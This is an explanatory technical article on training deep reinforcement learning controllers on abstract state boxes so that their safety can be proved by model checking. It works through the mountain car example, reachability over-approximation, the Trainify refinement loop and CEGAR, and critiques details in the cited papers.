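# Training deep reinforcement learning controllers on abstract states so that their safety can be verified

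## What must be proved about a learned controller, and why is it hard?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control a system by trial and error. The network reads the system's state, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and outputs an action. A numerical reward scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. A controller trained this way can do well on every tested run and still fail on an untested one, which is a serious problem if the system is a car or an aircraft. Formal verification aims for a proof that covers every possible run. Such proofs are difficult for neural networks, and the tools that attempt them often finish without an answer.

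Since 2021 a group at East China Normal University has worked on the problem by changing how controllers are trained. In *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), Jin, Zhang and colleagues trained controllers on a finite number of regions instead of infinitely many individual states. In *Trainify* (2022), Jin, Tian and colleagues added a loop that splits regions where a check fails and then retrains the controller. Looking at what a proof about an ordinary controller would involve helps explain why they restrict controllers this way.

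### The mountain car

The running example in the Trainify paper is mountain car, a standard exercise in which a small car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. The car's *state* is a pair of numbers, a position $p$ between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity $v$ between −0.07 and 0.07. The *action* $a$ is the force on the car, positive to the right and negative to the left. Time advances in steps of length $\Delta t$, and two equations, the *dynamics*, give the next state:

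$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t\,\Delta t$$

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + (a_t - m_c\, g \cos(3p_t))\,\Delta t$$

Here $m_c$ is the car's mass and $g$ is gravity, so the cosine term is the pull of the slope. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter et al., 2021) tests its verification tool on a version in which the slope term is $0.0025\cos(3p)$ and the engine contributes 0.0015 times a control signal, which lies between −1 and 1 in the standard task. Gravity is therefore stronger than the engine on the steepest part of the hill. A car that only pushes right from the valley floor, near $p = -0.52$, stalls partway up. It first has to roll back up the left-hand hill to gather speed.

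A *policy*, or controller, is a function $\pi$ that chooses an action for each state, and here it is a neural network. The reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches position 0.45, so the quickest climb earns the highest total. Training consists of many episodes, each beginning from a starting state. At every step, the network computes an action, and the simulator applies it and returns the next state and the reward. Also at every step, a loss function uses a sample of recorded steps to estimate how far the network's outputs are from better ones, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Deep Q-Network, one of the best-known algorithms, follows this pattern. Training guarantees nothing about states that the car never visited, and the reward contains no safety rule unless someone adds one.

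### Why a safe next step is not enough

Suppose the car must also obey a rule from the Trainify paper, which requires a velocity above 0.02 whenever the car is within 0.05 of position 0.2. The obvious check is to test, for each action in turn, whether the next state breaks the rule.

With $\Delta t = 1$ and the Verisig 2.0 constants, a car at position 0.128 with velocity 0.017 moves to 0.145 whatever the controller does. That is just outside the zone, so every action passes the check. But even at full throttle, the car's velocity drops to about 0.016, and one step later it is at 0.161, inside the zone, moving at about 0.015. With less throttle it would be slower still. The car could no longer be kept safe at 0.128, so the controller's mistake came earlier, when the car could still have gained more speed.

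A car approaching an obstacle may already be going too fast for its brakes to prevent a collision. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) gives this example, and calls the set of states from which an unsafe state is eventually unavoidable the *losing set*. If the exact losing set were known, checking one step at a time would work, but computing it exactly can be intractable.

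A proof therefore has to concern the *closed loop*, meaning the controller and the system it steers, taken together over many steps. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write it as a single map,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) = g(x_t),$$

where $f$ stands for the dynamics and $\pi$ for the controller. What matters is where $g$ leads after repeated application. Researchers do have tools for checking the network by itself, for instance that its output stays in some range for all inputs in some range. Ivanov, Weimer and Alur (2018), in *Verisig*, pointed out that those tools cannot establish closed-loop properties, because their constraints leave out the nonlinear dynamics. There is also a more basic worry, which the Verisig 2.0 paper raises: in general it is unclear which statement about the network alone would make the loop safe.

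### Writing the requirement down

*Model checking* is a well-developed method for verifying systems with finitely many states. It represents the system as a labelled transition graph, or *Kripke structure*, with a node for each state and an arrow from each state to every state that can follow it. The starting states are marked, and each node is labelled with the facts that hold there, such as "at the goal". An algorithm then checks the graph exhaustively and automatically against a logical formula. If the formula fails, the checker can return a *counterexample*, a state or path on which it fails.

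Jin and colleagues write their formulas in ACTL, a temporal logic whose formulas speak of all paths from a state. The letter A means "on every path". G means "at every point from here on", and F means "at some point, sooner or later". Two of their mountain car requirements read as follows:

- **AG(|p − 0.2| < 0.05 → v > 0.02)**: on every path, at every step, if the car is within 0.05 of position 0.2, then its velocity is above 0.02.
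- **AF(p > 0.45)**: on every path, the car eventually gets past position 0.45.

ACTL also has operators for "at the next step" and "until", which express rules such as requiring the system to stay inside a region until it reaches its target.

The AG formula is a *safety* property, meaning that something bad never happens, and the AF formula is a *liveness* property, meaning that something good eventually happens. A controller can satisfy either one without the other. For example, a car that stays parked in the valley never breaks the speed rule at 0.2, but it also never reaches the goal. A single finite run that ends in a bad state refutes a safety property, while refuting the AF formula requires an infinite run that never reaches the goal. In a finite graph, this is a path that avoids the goal and ends in a cycle.

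Many tools verify properties only over a limited time. For example, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines a reach-avoid specification over a fixed number of steps, which requires every trajectory from the starting set to reach the goal by the last step without entering a forbidden set along the way.

The words "on every path" matter even for a car with a deterministic controller. Each starting state has exactly one path, but the starting states form an interval, so there are infinitely many paths to cover. The full state space is infinite too, so it is impossible to build the whole graph that ordinary model checking would search.

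### Train first, verify afterwards

Developers usually train the controller as well as possible and then try to verify the finished network. Simulation is the easiest test to run. Akinwande and colleagues note that industry relies on it because it scales, but a finite sample of runs gives no formal guarantee. Another option is to find a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose decrease at every step proves that the system approaches its resting point. Suitable certificates are often hard to compute. A dominant approach is forward *reachability analysis*, which computes a set containing every state that the closed loop can enter from the given starting states.

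Tools cannot compute the exact set for nonlinear dynamics and neural controllers, so they compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly others. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, no real trajectory reaches one. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never reach them.

Verisig 2.0, for example, represents a set of states by a *Taylor model*, which is a polynomial together with an interval wide enough to contain the polynomial's approximation error.

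1. The tool starts from a set of states, for mountain car the positions between −0.53 and −0.5.
2. It passes the set through the network one layer at a time. The weighted sum inside a neuron is easy, since the same weights apply to the polynomials and to their error intervals. The neuron's activation function, an S-shaped curve, is harder. The tool bounds the range of the neuron's input, replaces the curve with a Taylor polynomial around the midpoint of that range, and uses Taylor's theorem to bound the worst error. That error goes into the interval. After the last layer the tool has a Taylor model of the action.
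3. It pushes the states and the action together through the dynamics for one control period, using Flow\*, an existing tool for systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour.
4. It takes the resulting set as the new starting set and repeats.

Other verifiers bound each neuron's output between straight lines. Li and colleagues give the formulas for ReLU, the activation function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. If the input can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the upper line is $(x+1)/2$, which at $x = 0$ allows an output of 0.5 where the true output is 0. If the input lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the gap at $x = 0$ is only 0.05. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, so the standard remedy for a loose bound is to split the box. However, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

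### Why the error grows

Every pass through the loop adds some states to the set that the system cannot reach, and the tool includes them in the next pass as if they were reachable. A single step of mountain car shows how this happens, even without the network. Take all states with position between −0.6 and −0.4 and velocity between 0 and 0.02, and apply the same action, 0.001, to all of them. The equations put the new position between −0.6 and −0.38 and the new velocity between about 0.0001 and 0.0216. The box with those sides includes a car at −0.38 that is almost at rest. That state is unreachable, because only a car that began at −0.4 with velocity 0.02 gets as far as −0.38, and it arrives with velocity about 0.020. The box does not record how position and velocity are related, so from here on the tool must also account for what the controller would do in that unreachable state.

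Specialists call this the *wrapping effect*, and it compounds with each step. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box with sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, so ten steps of turning and boxing multiply the width by 32. Taylor models keep more of the dependency between variables than boxes do, but multiplying two of them also multiplies the error interval of each by the range of the other's polynomial, so large sets produce large errors. Combining one method for the network with another for the dynamics can produce even larger errors. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* describes how converting between the two methods' set formats loses dependency information in every control cycle, until the accumulated error makes the result useless.

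Verisig 2.0 uses two methods to slow the growth. It rotates the coordinates to line the set up with the axes before enclosing anything in a box. Once the error interval exceeds both one per cent of the set's range and a tiny absolute threshold, it also replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no error interval, because polynomials lose less precision than intervals do in later steps.

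For this reason, a verifier can return "unknown" even when the controller is good. The original Verisig returned "unknown" for a mountain car network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, but Verisig 2.0 proved that the same network reaches the goal from every state in the starting set.

If verification of a finished network returns "unknown", more training may or may not help. Jin and colleagues argue that there is no evidence that alternating ordinary training with verification makes a system more reliable, because changing the weights can affect the property being verified unpredictably. Their method does verification during training and gives every state in a region the same action, so the check no longer requires bounds on the network.

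### What the proofs assume

That line of work assumes that the equations for the dynamics are known, as they are for mountain car. It also assumes that actions are deterministic, so each state has one action and one successor, although Jin and colleagues loosen this slightly in the 2021 paper by letting the successor deviate by a bounded amount in each dimension. The state must be a short list of numbers, each with a lower and an upper limit. The control tasks in the Trainify paper need at most four. Finally, the specification must be a formula, such as the two above, rather than an informal description like "drives sensibly".

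The first assumption seems to matter most. Such a proof applies to the equations, so if the real car is heavier than $m_c$, or the hill has a different shape, the guarantee may not hold.

### No method can always decide

Better tools leave fewer unknowns, but they cannot eliminate them for general systems. A *hybrid automaton* is a mathematical model that combines a finite set of modes with continuously changing variables, as in a tank whose water level rises or falls depending on a valve. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, proved that reachability is decidable for some restricted classes of these automata but undecidable for slightly wider ones, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. Adding a single stopwatch to an automaton with clocks is enough to make reachability undecidable.

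Reachability can be undecidable even when the physical system is simple. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows this for a system that just copies the controller's output into the next state. The controller is a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs that carries out one step of a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose halting problem is undecidable. Running the control loop runs the machine, so an algorithm for reachability would also solve the halting problem. The construction needs counters that grow without limit and runs of unlimited length, so it doesn't directly cover a car in a bounded valley or a check over a fixed number of steps. In those cases, the difficulty is more the amount of computation and the looseness of the bounds. Even for a single pass through a ReLU network, deciding whether the output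 can fall in a given set is NP-complete.

A failed proof does not show that a controller is unsafe. Kresse and colleagues define *certified safety* as the over-approximated reachable set staying clear of the unsafe states up to a given horizon. A controller that meets this definition is safe under the modelled dynamics, but one that doesn't may still be safe. Showing that a controller is unsafe requires an actual violation, so the verifier that Li and colleagues describe searches for violating states as well as computing bounds. It can return verified, falsified or unknown.

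## How does training on abstract states make a controller checkable?

In 2021 Jin and colleagues gave the network the region containing the current state instead of the exact state. They assumed that trained controllers mostly take the same action in neighbouring states anyway.

### From states to boxes

Suppose a state consists of $n$ numbers, the $i$-th of which lies between $L_i$ and $U_i$. The designer picks a width $d_i$ for each dimension and cuts the range into intervals of that width. An *abstract state* is a box with one interval per dimension,

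$$B = [l_1, u_1] \times \dots \times [l_n, u_n],$$

and the list of widths $(d_1, \dots, d_n)$ is the *granularity*. A function $\alpha$ maps each concrete state $s$ to the box $\alpha(s)$ that contains it.

Jin and colleagues illustrate this on the mountain car with boxes 0.2 wide in position and 0.02 wide in velocity. A car at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01 and a car at position 0.03 with velocity 0.002 both fall in the box $[0, 0.2] \times [0, 0.02]$. With grid lines at multiples of those widths, 72 boxes cover the whole state space, in nine columns and eight rows. For their main mountain car controller, they used much smaller boxes, $10^{-5}$ wide in position and $10^{-6}$ wide in velocity, which makes about 25 billion boxes. Each additional state dimension multiplies the count by the number of intervals along that dimension.

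### What changes in the network and in training

A mountain car network normally has two inputs, position and velocity. Jin and colleagues used four, the lower and upper bounds of the interval for each dimension. The network receives the same four numbers, 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02, for both of the cars just mentioned, so with fixed weights it produces the same output for both. On a uniform grid the upper bound is redundant, since it always equals the lower bound plus the width. In Trainify, boxes vary in size, so the upper bound adds information.

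*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) puts the conversion to abstract states inside the network, as an extra layer before the first hidden layer. Training never changes the weights leading into that layer, so the training algorithm can handle the network like any other.

Deep Q-Network (DQN) needs only small changes to its training loop. At every step, a lookup function finds the box that contains the current state, say (0.19, 0.01), and the network uses the bounds of that box to estimate how much reward each action will bring. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. The records it stores to compute the loss contain boxes instead of exact states.

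The simulator still has to apply each action to the concrete state. If it instead moved the car to the middle of its box after every step, the car would never leave its first column of boxes, because the nearest edge in position would be 0.1 away and the top speed is 0.07 per step.

Training on abstract states makes the stored records look random even though the equations are not. The same action from the same box can move one car into the next column and leave another where it was. DQN can learn from random transitions, but the standard theory assumes that their probabilities depend only on the current input, and here they also depend on where the car is within the box. The Trainify paper, by Jin and colleagues, cites in support Abel's 2020 dissertation on abstraction in reinforcement learning, which concluded that learning on an abstraction can preserve near-optimal behaviour. The paper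 also notes that Abel's theory focuses on finite state spaces, so for a continuous system like the car the evidence has to come mostly from experiments.

In 2021 Jin and colleagues made the same change to two other training algorithms. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) trains a network that outputs a continuous action, such as a force, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy. With all three algorithms, the network takes a single action for each box only once training has finished and exploration is switched off. During training, the action for a box can vary because the weights keep changing and exploration adds random actions.

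On a uniform grid, finding a state's box takes one division per dimension. Trainify splits individual boxes when a check fails. After that, no simple formula gives a state's box, so Trainify stores the boxes in an *R-tree*, a search tree for rectangles. Each leaf holds boxes, and each inner node holds the smallest rectangle that encloses everything below it. A search for (0.19, 0.01) skips every branch whose rectangle does not contain that point. The tree can also quickly return all boxes that overlap a given rectangle, which helps when building the graph for the model checker.

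### One query to the network per box

Kresse and colleagues use the term *piecewise-constant* for controllers that give every state in a box the same action. To find out what such a controller does anywhere in box $B$, it is enough to run the network once on the bounds of $B$ and record the action $a = \pi(B)$. What remains is to find where the dynamics $f$ can take the states in $B$ under that one action. That set can have an awkward curved shape, so Trainify encloses it in a box $V$ by solving two optimisation problems for each dimension $i$:

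$$l'_i = \min_{s \in B} f_i(s, a), \qquad u'_i = \max_{s \in B} f_i(s, a).$$

With an ordinary controller, $a$ in these formulas would be $\pi(s)$, which varies with $s$, so the optimisation would have to include the network. Here $a$ is a constant, so the network's size and activation function don't affect the bounds, and the only source of error in them is the dynamics. For the car, there are four such optimisation problems per box.

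In 2021 Jin and colleagues used a slightly looser formula, which bounds the change in each dimension and adds those bounds to the edges of the box. If a one-dimensional system halves its state at every step and the box is $[0, 1]$, the change lies between −0.5 and 0. Their formula therefore gives $[-0.5, 1]$, while optimising the next state directly gives $[0, 0.5]$. Both contain every real successor. Other shapes, such as octagons, would fit the curved set more closely than a box, but Jin and colleagues point out that an octagon takes twice as much work to compute.

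### A worked step

Take the box $[0, 0.2] \times [0, 0.02]$ and suppose that the network's action for it is 0.001, a mild push to the right. With $\Delta t = 1$, the next position is $p + v$ and the next velocity is

$$v + 0.001 - 0.0025\cos(3p).$$

The position is easy, since $p + v$ runs from 0 to 0.22. For the velocity, the cosine falls from 1 at $p = 0$ to about 0.825 at $p = 0.2$. The lowest value is therefore $0 + 0.001 - 0.0025 = -0.0015$, and the highest is about $0.02 + 0.001 - 0.0021 = 0.0189$. The successor box is about $[0, 0.22] \times [-0.0015, 0.0189]$. (The Trainify paper prints the velocity interval as −0.0035 to 0.0165, which does not follow from its equation. Those numbers fit a push to the left, with the slope of $p = 0$ everywhere. On this grid the difference changes nothing.)

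The successor box overlaps four boxes of the grid, and the graph gets an arrow to each. In this case a real car can make each of the four moves:

| Arrow to | A car that starts at | lands at |
|---|---|---|
| $[0, 0.2] \times [0, 0.02]$ | (0.1, 0.01) | (0.11, 0.0086) |
| $[0.2, 0.4] \times [0, 0.02]$ | (0.19, 0.015) | (0.205, 0.0139) |
| $[0, 0.2] \times [-0.02, 0]$ | (0.1, 0.001) | (0.101, −0.0004) |
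| $[0.2, 0.4] \times [-0.02, 0]$ | (0.1995, 0.0007) | (0.2002, −0.0004) |

The first arrow leads from the box back to itself, so the graph contains an infinite path that never leaves the box. No real car can follow that path. Throughout the box, the pull of the slope is stronger than the push, and the car's velocity falls by at least 0.00106 at every step, so within 19 steps any car has either crossed into the next column or started to roll back. The self-loop doesn't make a safety formula fail as long as the box itself is safe. But if the box is reachable, the self-loop alone makes a liveness formula such as AF(p > 0.45) fail, because the model checker finds a path on which the car never gets past 0.45. Such a counterexample, which no real trajectory matches, is called *spurious*.

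The graph can also contain longer paths that no real car could follow. The successors in the example get no further than position 0.22, but the next step starts from the whole box, which extends to 0.4. The graph can therefore contain a two-step path from $[0, 0.2]$ to $[0.4, 0.6]$, although a real car needs at least three steps at top speed. Smaller boxes reduce both problems, and Trainify shrinks the boxes where a check has failed.

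### Building the graph

The program starts by putting the boxes that contain starting states in a queue. It then takes out one box at a time, runs the network on it, bounds the successor states and draws an arrow to every box they might be in. It adds any of these boxes that it has not already queued. Because the number of boxes is finite, the queue eventually empties, and the finished graph covers runs of any length.

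The program only has to list the boxes that it can reach. For the mountain car, the search in the 2021 paper started from a very narrow set of positions and visited about 1.3 million of the 25 billion boxes. Jin and colleagues also limit the search to ten million boxes. If it reaches this limit, the result covers only the explored part of the graph and is not a proof for the whole system. To allow for disturbances, they widen each successor interval by a fixed amount $\epsilon_i$ on both sides before looking for overlaps.

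A grid interval $[l_i, u_i)$ overlaps the successor interval $[l'_i, u'_i]$ when $l_i \le u'_i$ and $l'_i < u_i$. The condition printed in the Trainify paper instead checks whether one end of the grid interval lies inside the successor interval, so it misses a grid interval that contains the successor interval completely. If all successors landed well inside one box, that box would get no arrow. R-tree libraries normally make the correct comparison, so the mistake may well be only in the paper's text.

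The program then labels each node with the facts that hold there. Jin and colleagues label a box with a fact only if it holds for every state in the box. The box from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore doesn't get the label "p > 0.45", although most of it lies beyond 0.45. No other box on the coarse grid extends past 0.45, so AF(p > 0.45) could not pass however well the controller drove the car.

The labelling rule is safe for conditional requirements, such as the speed rule near position 0.2, if it treats the whole implication as one fact. The box $[0.2, 0.4] \times [0, 0.02]$ lies only partly within 0.05 of position 0.2, so the fact "within 0.05 of 0.2" doesn't hold for the whole box. If the program labelled that fact separately, the model checker would not apply the speed rule there and would miss the violation by a car at 0.22 with velocity 0.01. The implication as a whole fails for this box, so labelling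 it as one fact lets the checker detect the violation.

Existing software can then check whether the property holds on the graph. In 2021 Jin and colleagues wrote their properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas also apply to all paths, and used a library called Spot. Spot turns the negated formula into an automaton that accepts only violating paths, then searches for a path shared by the automaton and the graph. If it finds none, the property holds on the graph. Trainify uses ACTL and the Python library pyModelChecking.

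For systems with many dimensions, Jin and colleagues shrink the graph by keeping only the dimensions that occur in the formula and merging all boxes that agree on them. One merged node has an arrow to another if any box in the first had an arrow to any box in the second. Merging can add paths but cannot remove any, so an ACTL formula that holds on the smaller graph also holds on the original.

Merging can easily discard information needed to check a property. AF(p > 0.45) involves only position, so the merged mountain car graph would have one node per position interval. The car has to roll left and then right over the same positions, so the merged graph has either arrows in both directions between neighbouring nodes or a node with an arrow to itself. Either way, it contains an endless path that never reaches the goal, so the nodes must also keep velocity for this property.

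### Why a pass on the graph covers every real run

The 2021 paper proves that the graph includes every real transition. $T^\#(B)$ denotes the set of boxes that arrows from $B$ lead to.

**Soundness theorem.** For every box $B$ and every concrete state $s$ in it, the box of the real next state is in $T^\#(B)$:

$$\alpha(f(s, \pi(B))) \in T^\#(B).$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. Let $a = \pi(B)$ and let $s' = f(s, a)$. Since the controller takes action $a$ everywhere in $B$, $s'$ really is the state that follows $s$.
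2. In each dimension, $l'_i$ is the smallest value that any state in $B$ can lead to and $u'_i$ is the largest. The state $s$ is in $B$, so $l'_i \le s'_i \le u'_i$, and $s'$ lies in the successor box $V$.
3. The state $s'$ also lies in its own box, $\alpha(s')$. The boxes $V$ and $\alpha(s')$ have a point in common, so they overlap.
4. The program draws an arrow from $B$ to every box that overlaps $V$, so it draws one to $\alpha(s')$.

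Step 4 has a gap at the grid lines if the boxes are closed, as they are in the 2021 paper, because a car at exactly 0.2 then belongs to two boxes. The paper uses the smallest set of boxes that covers $V$. This set may include only one of the two boxes, while the lookup function returns the other. Tian and colleagues define boxes by $l_i \le x_i < u_i$, so each state belongs to exactly one box. This closes the gap if the overlap test follows the same convention.

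The theorem covers one step, and applying it repeatedly covers a whole run. If a real run passes through $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the graph has an arrow from $\alpha(s_0)$ to $\alpha(s_1)$, another from $\alpha(s_1)$ to $\alpha(s_2)$, and so on, so every real run has a matching path. For this reason, Zhang, in *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, calls the graph a *simulation* of the trained system. If a formula holds on all paths of the graph, it holds on the paths that match real runs. It then holds on the real runs too, because a label is true of every state in its box.

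This argument works only for formulas about all paths. A claim that *some* path reaches the goal could be true on the graph because of a spurious path.

### Are the computed bounds true bounds?

Step 2 of the proof needs the true minimum and maximum over the box. Trainify computes its values with SciPy, a general scientific computing library. Jin and colleagues don't name the routine they used or claim that it always finds the global optimum. Many of SciPy's optimisers are local: they start at some point and keep moving to better points nearby until there are none.

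If the optimiser misses the maximum, the successor box is too small and the graph may lack an arrow. The model checker could then approve a controller that breaks the rule. This is worse than a loose bound, which can only prevent a proof.

This could happen with a wider box that covers positions from −0.2 to 0.4 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, with the same push of 0.001. The slope term $-0.0025\cos(3p)$ is lowest at $p = 0$ and rises on both sides. If a local search for the highest next velocity starts to the left of 0, it stops at $p = -0.2$ and returns about 0.0189. The true maximum is about 0.0201, at $p = 0.4$. The grid line at 0.02 lies between these two values, so the graph would have no arrow to the row of faster boxes, although some cars in the box do move there.

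A local search is much less likely to miss the optimum on a small box. The dynamics there are close to linear, so the optimum is usually at a corner, and the search will normally find it. I would guess that few of Trainify's reported results depend on such an error, but I have not proved this.

Rounding raises the same issue on a smaller scale. The highest velocity in the worked example is closer to 0.018937, so writing it as 0.0189 excludes a speed that a real car can reach. Computers round at about the sixteenth digit, and optimisers often stop well before that, once further improvement falls below a set tolerance. An error this small matters only when a bound lies right next to a grid line, which can easily happen. The lower position bound in the worked example lies exactly on one.

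Interval arithmetic avoids both problems. It computes with ranges instead of single numbers, and if it always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, the result is sure to contain the true range. Each variable occurs only once in the velocity equation, so interval arithmetic gives the true range, apart from rounding, without a search. When a variable occurs several times, the computed range may be too wide, which makes the result less precise but still sound.

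Kresse and colleagues explicitly assume a method of bounding successors that omits no real trajectory, and their guarantees depend on that assumption. They also require a bound on all states that the system passes through between two controller decisions, since a vehicle could cross a narrow unsafe zone in that time. Trainify's graph records states only at the decision steps. That is enough for the mountain car, whose equations define no states in between, but for a system that moves continuously, the graph would omit the states between steps.

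### Splitting the boxes after training instead

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also looked for boxes with a single action, but only after training. They trained an ordinary DQN controller on exact states, then used a tool called MOSAIC to find regions where it takes the same action throughout.

For each action, MOSAIC adds a layer to the trained network whose output is negative where the controller chooses that action and positive where it doesn't. It then computes bounds on this output over a box of states. If the upper bound is below zero, the controller takes the action everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is above zero, the controller never takes the action there. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the box in half across its longest side and repeats the check on each half until the result is clear or it reaches a preset precision.

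This takes a lot of computation, partly because every attempt needs new bounds on the network. MOSAIC uses straight-line bounds on ReLU neurons, and when these are loose it splits boxes that already have a single action. The shape of the regions adds more computation, because the border between two actions is usually slanted or curved. No finite set of boxes fits such a border exactly, so MOSAIC keeps splitting boxes along the whole border down to the precision limit. Halving the width of the boxes in every dimension doubles the number of boxes along the border in a two-dimensional system and multiplies it by eight in a four-dimensional one.

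Boxes may also need splitting again at every step, because MOSAIC does not round successors to a fixed grid and so each step produces new boxes in new places. Bacci and Parker built their models for up to seven time steps, with networks of three 64-neuron layers. The pendulum model had about 160,000 states and took roughly 50 minutes, and the cartpole model had about 75,000 states and took roughly 30 minutes. The approach may not work at all if the controller's actions are continuous, because every state may then have a different action, as Tian and colleagues observe.

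Those times are not directly comparable with Trainify's, because Bacci and Parker computed upper bounds on the probability of failure when the hardware is unreliable. In their tests, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being carried out twice. They used interval arithmetic for the dynamics, so their bounds do not depend on an optimiser finding the right point. Their method can also check controllers trained on exact states, whereas Trainify can only check those trained on boxes from the start.

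## How do counterexamples decide where the abstraction is refined?

Smaller boxes make the graph more exact, but the uniform grid in the 2021 paper needed 25 billion of them for a system with only two dimensions. Trainify starts with large boxes and splits those where a check fails. The idea comes from hardware and program verification, where the system being checked stays the same between rounds, whereas in Trainify the controller changes too.

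### Refinement for a system that stays fixed

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, described the original method, usually shortened to CEGAR. They wanted to check designs with a finite number of states that was still far too large to search directly. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Group the states. The tool collects the conditions that occur in the program and the formula, and puts two states in one group if no condition tells them apart. If $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the conditions are $x = y$, $x < y$ and $y = 2$, the nine possible pairs fall into five groups.
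2. Check the formula on the graph of groups. If it holds there, it holds for the program, and the procedure stops.
3. If it fails, test whether the counterexample is real. If it is, report it and stop.
4. If it is spurious, split one group so that this counterexample disappears, and go back to step 2.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate a spurious counterexample with a traffic light that runs from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to be checked is that the light always turns red again. If the abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go", that state has a transition to itself, because green leads to yellow. The model checker then finds the endless path red, go, go, go and so on.

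The tool tests this path by following the real light along it. Red, green and yellow match the first three states, but yellow leads to red, so no real run matches the fourth. The tool finds the shortest beginning of the path that no real run matches and splits the last abstract state in it. Here it splits "go" back into green and yellow, and the property passes.

Checking a few steps is enough to test an endless path, because "go" contains only two real states. A run that stayed in "go" for three states in a row would have to visit one of those two twice, and it could then repeat the same steps forever. This argument does not work for the mountain car, because every box contains infinitely many states.

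There are usually many ways to split a group of states. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest split that removes the counterexample is NP-hard, so their tool uses one that it can compute quickly but that may not be the coarsest. They tried it on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code, which two existing model checkers had failed to verify. After three refinements, the tool found a subtle error in the design.

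For formulas whose counterexamples are paths or loops, the method always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. Every refinement splits a group, and a finite set of states can only be split a finite number of times.

### Trainify's loop

Jin and colleagues put training inside the loop:

1. Train the controller on the current boxes.
2. Build the abstract transition graph.
3. Check every formula on the graph. If all of them hold, stop and keep the controller.
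4. Otherwise, split the boxes where a formula fails, update the R-tree and resume training.

A counterexample here is a single box where the formula fails, whereas Clarke and colleagues work with a whole path. Splitting the box makes the graph more precise and also gives the network two new inputs, because the network takes a box's bounds as input. It may therefore output a different action for each half, even before further training. This is useful if the old box contained states that needed different actions.

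A failed check affects the next controller only through the boxes, because the reward stays the same, at least in the loop that Jin and colleagues describe. If the controller broke a rule because its boxes were too coarse, splitting them may well fix the problem. But if breaking the rule earns more reward, smaller boxes won't discourage it, unless the designer included a penalty in the reward from the start.

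### Splitting and merging by the dimensions in the formula

Halving a box in all $n$ dimensions gives $2^n$ smaller boxes. Cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, has a four-dimensional state, so each failing box would become 16. Trainify avoids much of this growth by halving only the dimensions that occur in the formula. For cartpole, these are the cart's position and the pole's angle, so each failing box becomes four.

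For the mountain car, Jin and colleagues suppose that the formula AF(p ≥ 0.45) fails on the box $[0, 0.2] \times [0, 0.02]$. Position is the only variable in the formula, so Trainify splits the box into $[0, 0.1] \times [0, 0.02]$ and $[0.1, 0.2] \times [0, 0.02]$.

The dimensions in the formula also determine which boxes Trainify can merge before checking a large graph. With $K$ for the full graph, $\hat K$ for the merged graph and $\models$ for "satisfies", the theorem that justifies merging is

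$$\hat K \models \Phi \;\Rightarrow\; K \models \Phi.$$

It holds because every path in $K$ has a counterpart in $\hat K$ on which the facts in $\Phi$ hold at the same points.

A formula can fail on $\hat K$ and still hold on $K$ because merging states can also add paths, such as the endless rocking that appears when velocities are removed from the mountain car graph.

### Can splitting position remove the self-loop?

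In their example, Jin and colleagues split the box that has a spurious transition to itself under a push of 0.001. Their paper does not examine whether halving the position interval removes this loop, but the mountain car equations show that it cannot.

Any narrower box $[a, b] \times [0, 0.02]$ inside the original one includes some cars at rest, so the range of next positions still begins at $a$. It also includes cars moving at nearly 0.02, so the range of next velocities still extends to almost 0.019. The successor box therefore overlaps $[a, b] \times [0, 0.02]$ however close together $a$ and $b$ are, and Trainify draws the arrow.

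In reality, no car stays in a narrow enough box for even one step. After eight halvings, the position interval is about 0.0008 wide. A car that moves less than this in a step has a velocity below 0.0008. Its velocity falls by at least 0.00106 in the same step, so the car starts rolling backwards and its velocity leaves the interval. Trainify's abstraction doesn't capture this because it bounds position and velocity separately, so the successor box combines the positions of the slow cars with the velocities of the fast ones.

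Retraining doesn't remove the arrow either, because in one step the engine changes the velocity by at most 0.0015 and the slope by at most 0.0025. Together they shift the velocities by at most 0.004, so an interval 0.02 wide still overlaps its shifted copy.

Halving the velocity interval does work. After five halvings, each interval is 0.000625 wide. If the new boxes keep the push of 0.001, every car in them loses more than 0.000625 of velocity in a single step, so each arrow leads to a lower velocity interval and no path can stay in the original box forever.

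Some loops occur in the actual system, so splitting abstract states along any dimension cannot remove them. For example, at a position of about 0.386, a push of 0.001 exactly cancels the pull of the slope, so a car at rest there never moves unless the controller chooses a different action.

This affects the whole property because the car starts at rest in the standard task, so its starting box has a velocity interval that includes zero. If that interval is wider than 0.004, the box has a transition back to itself under every action, and AF(p > 0.45) fails for every network. The splitting rule never narrows the velocity interval, because the formula contains only position.

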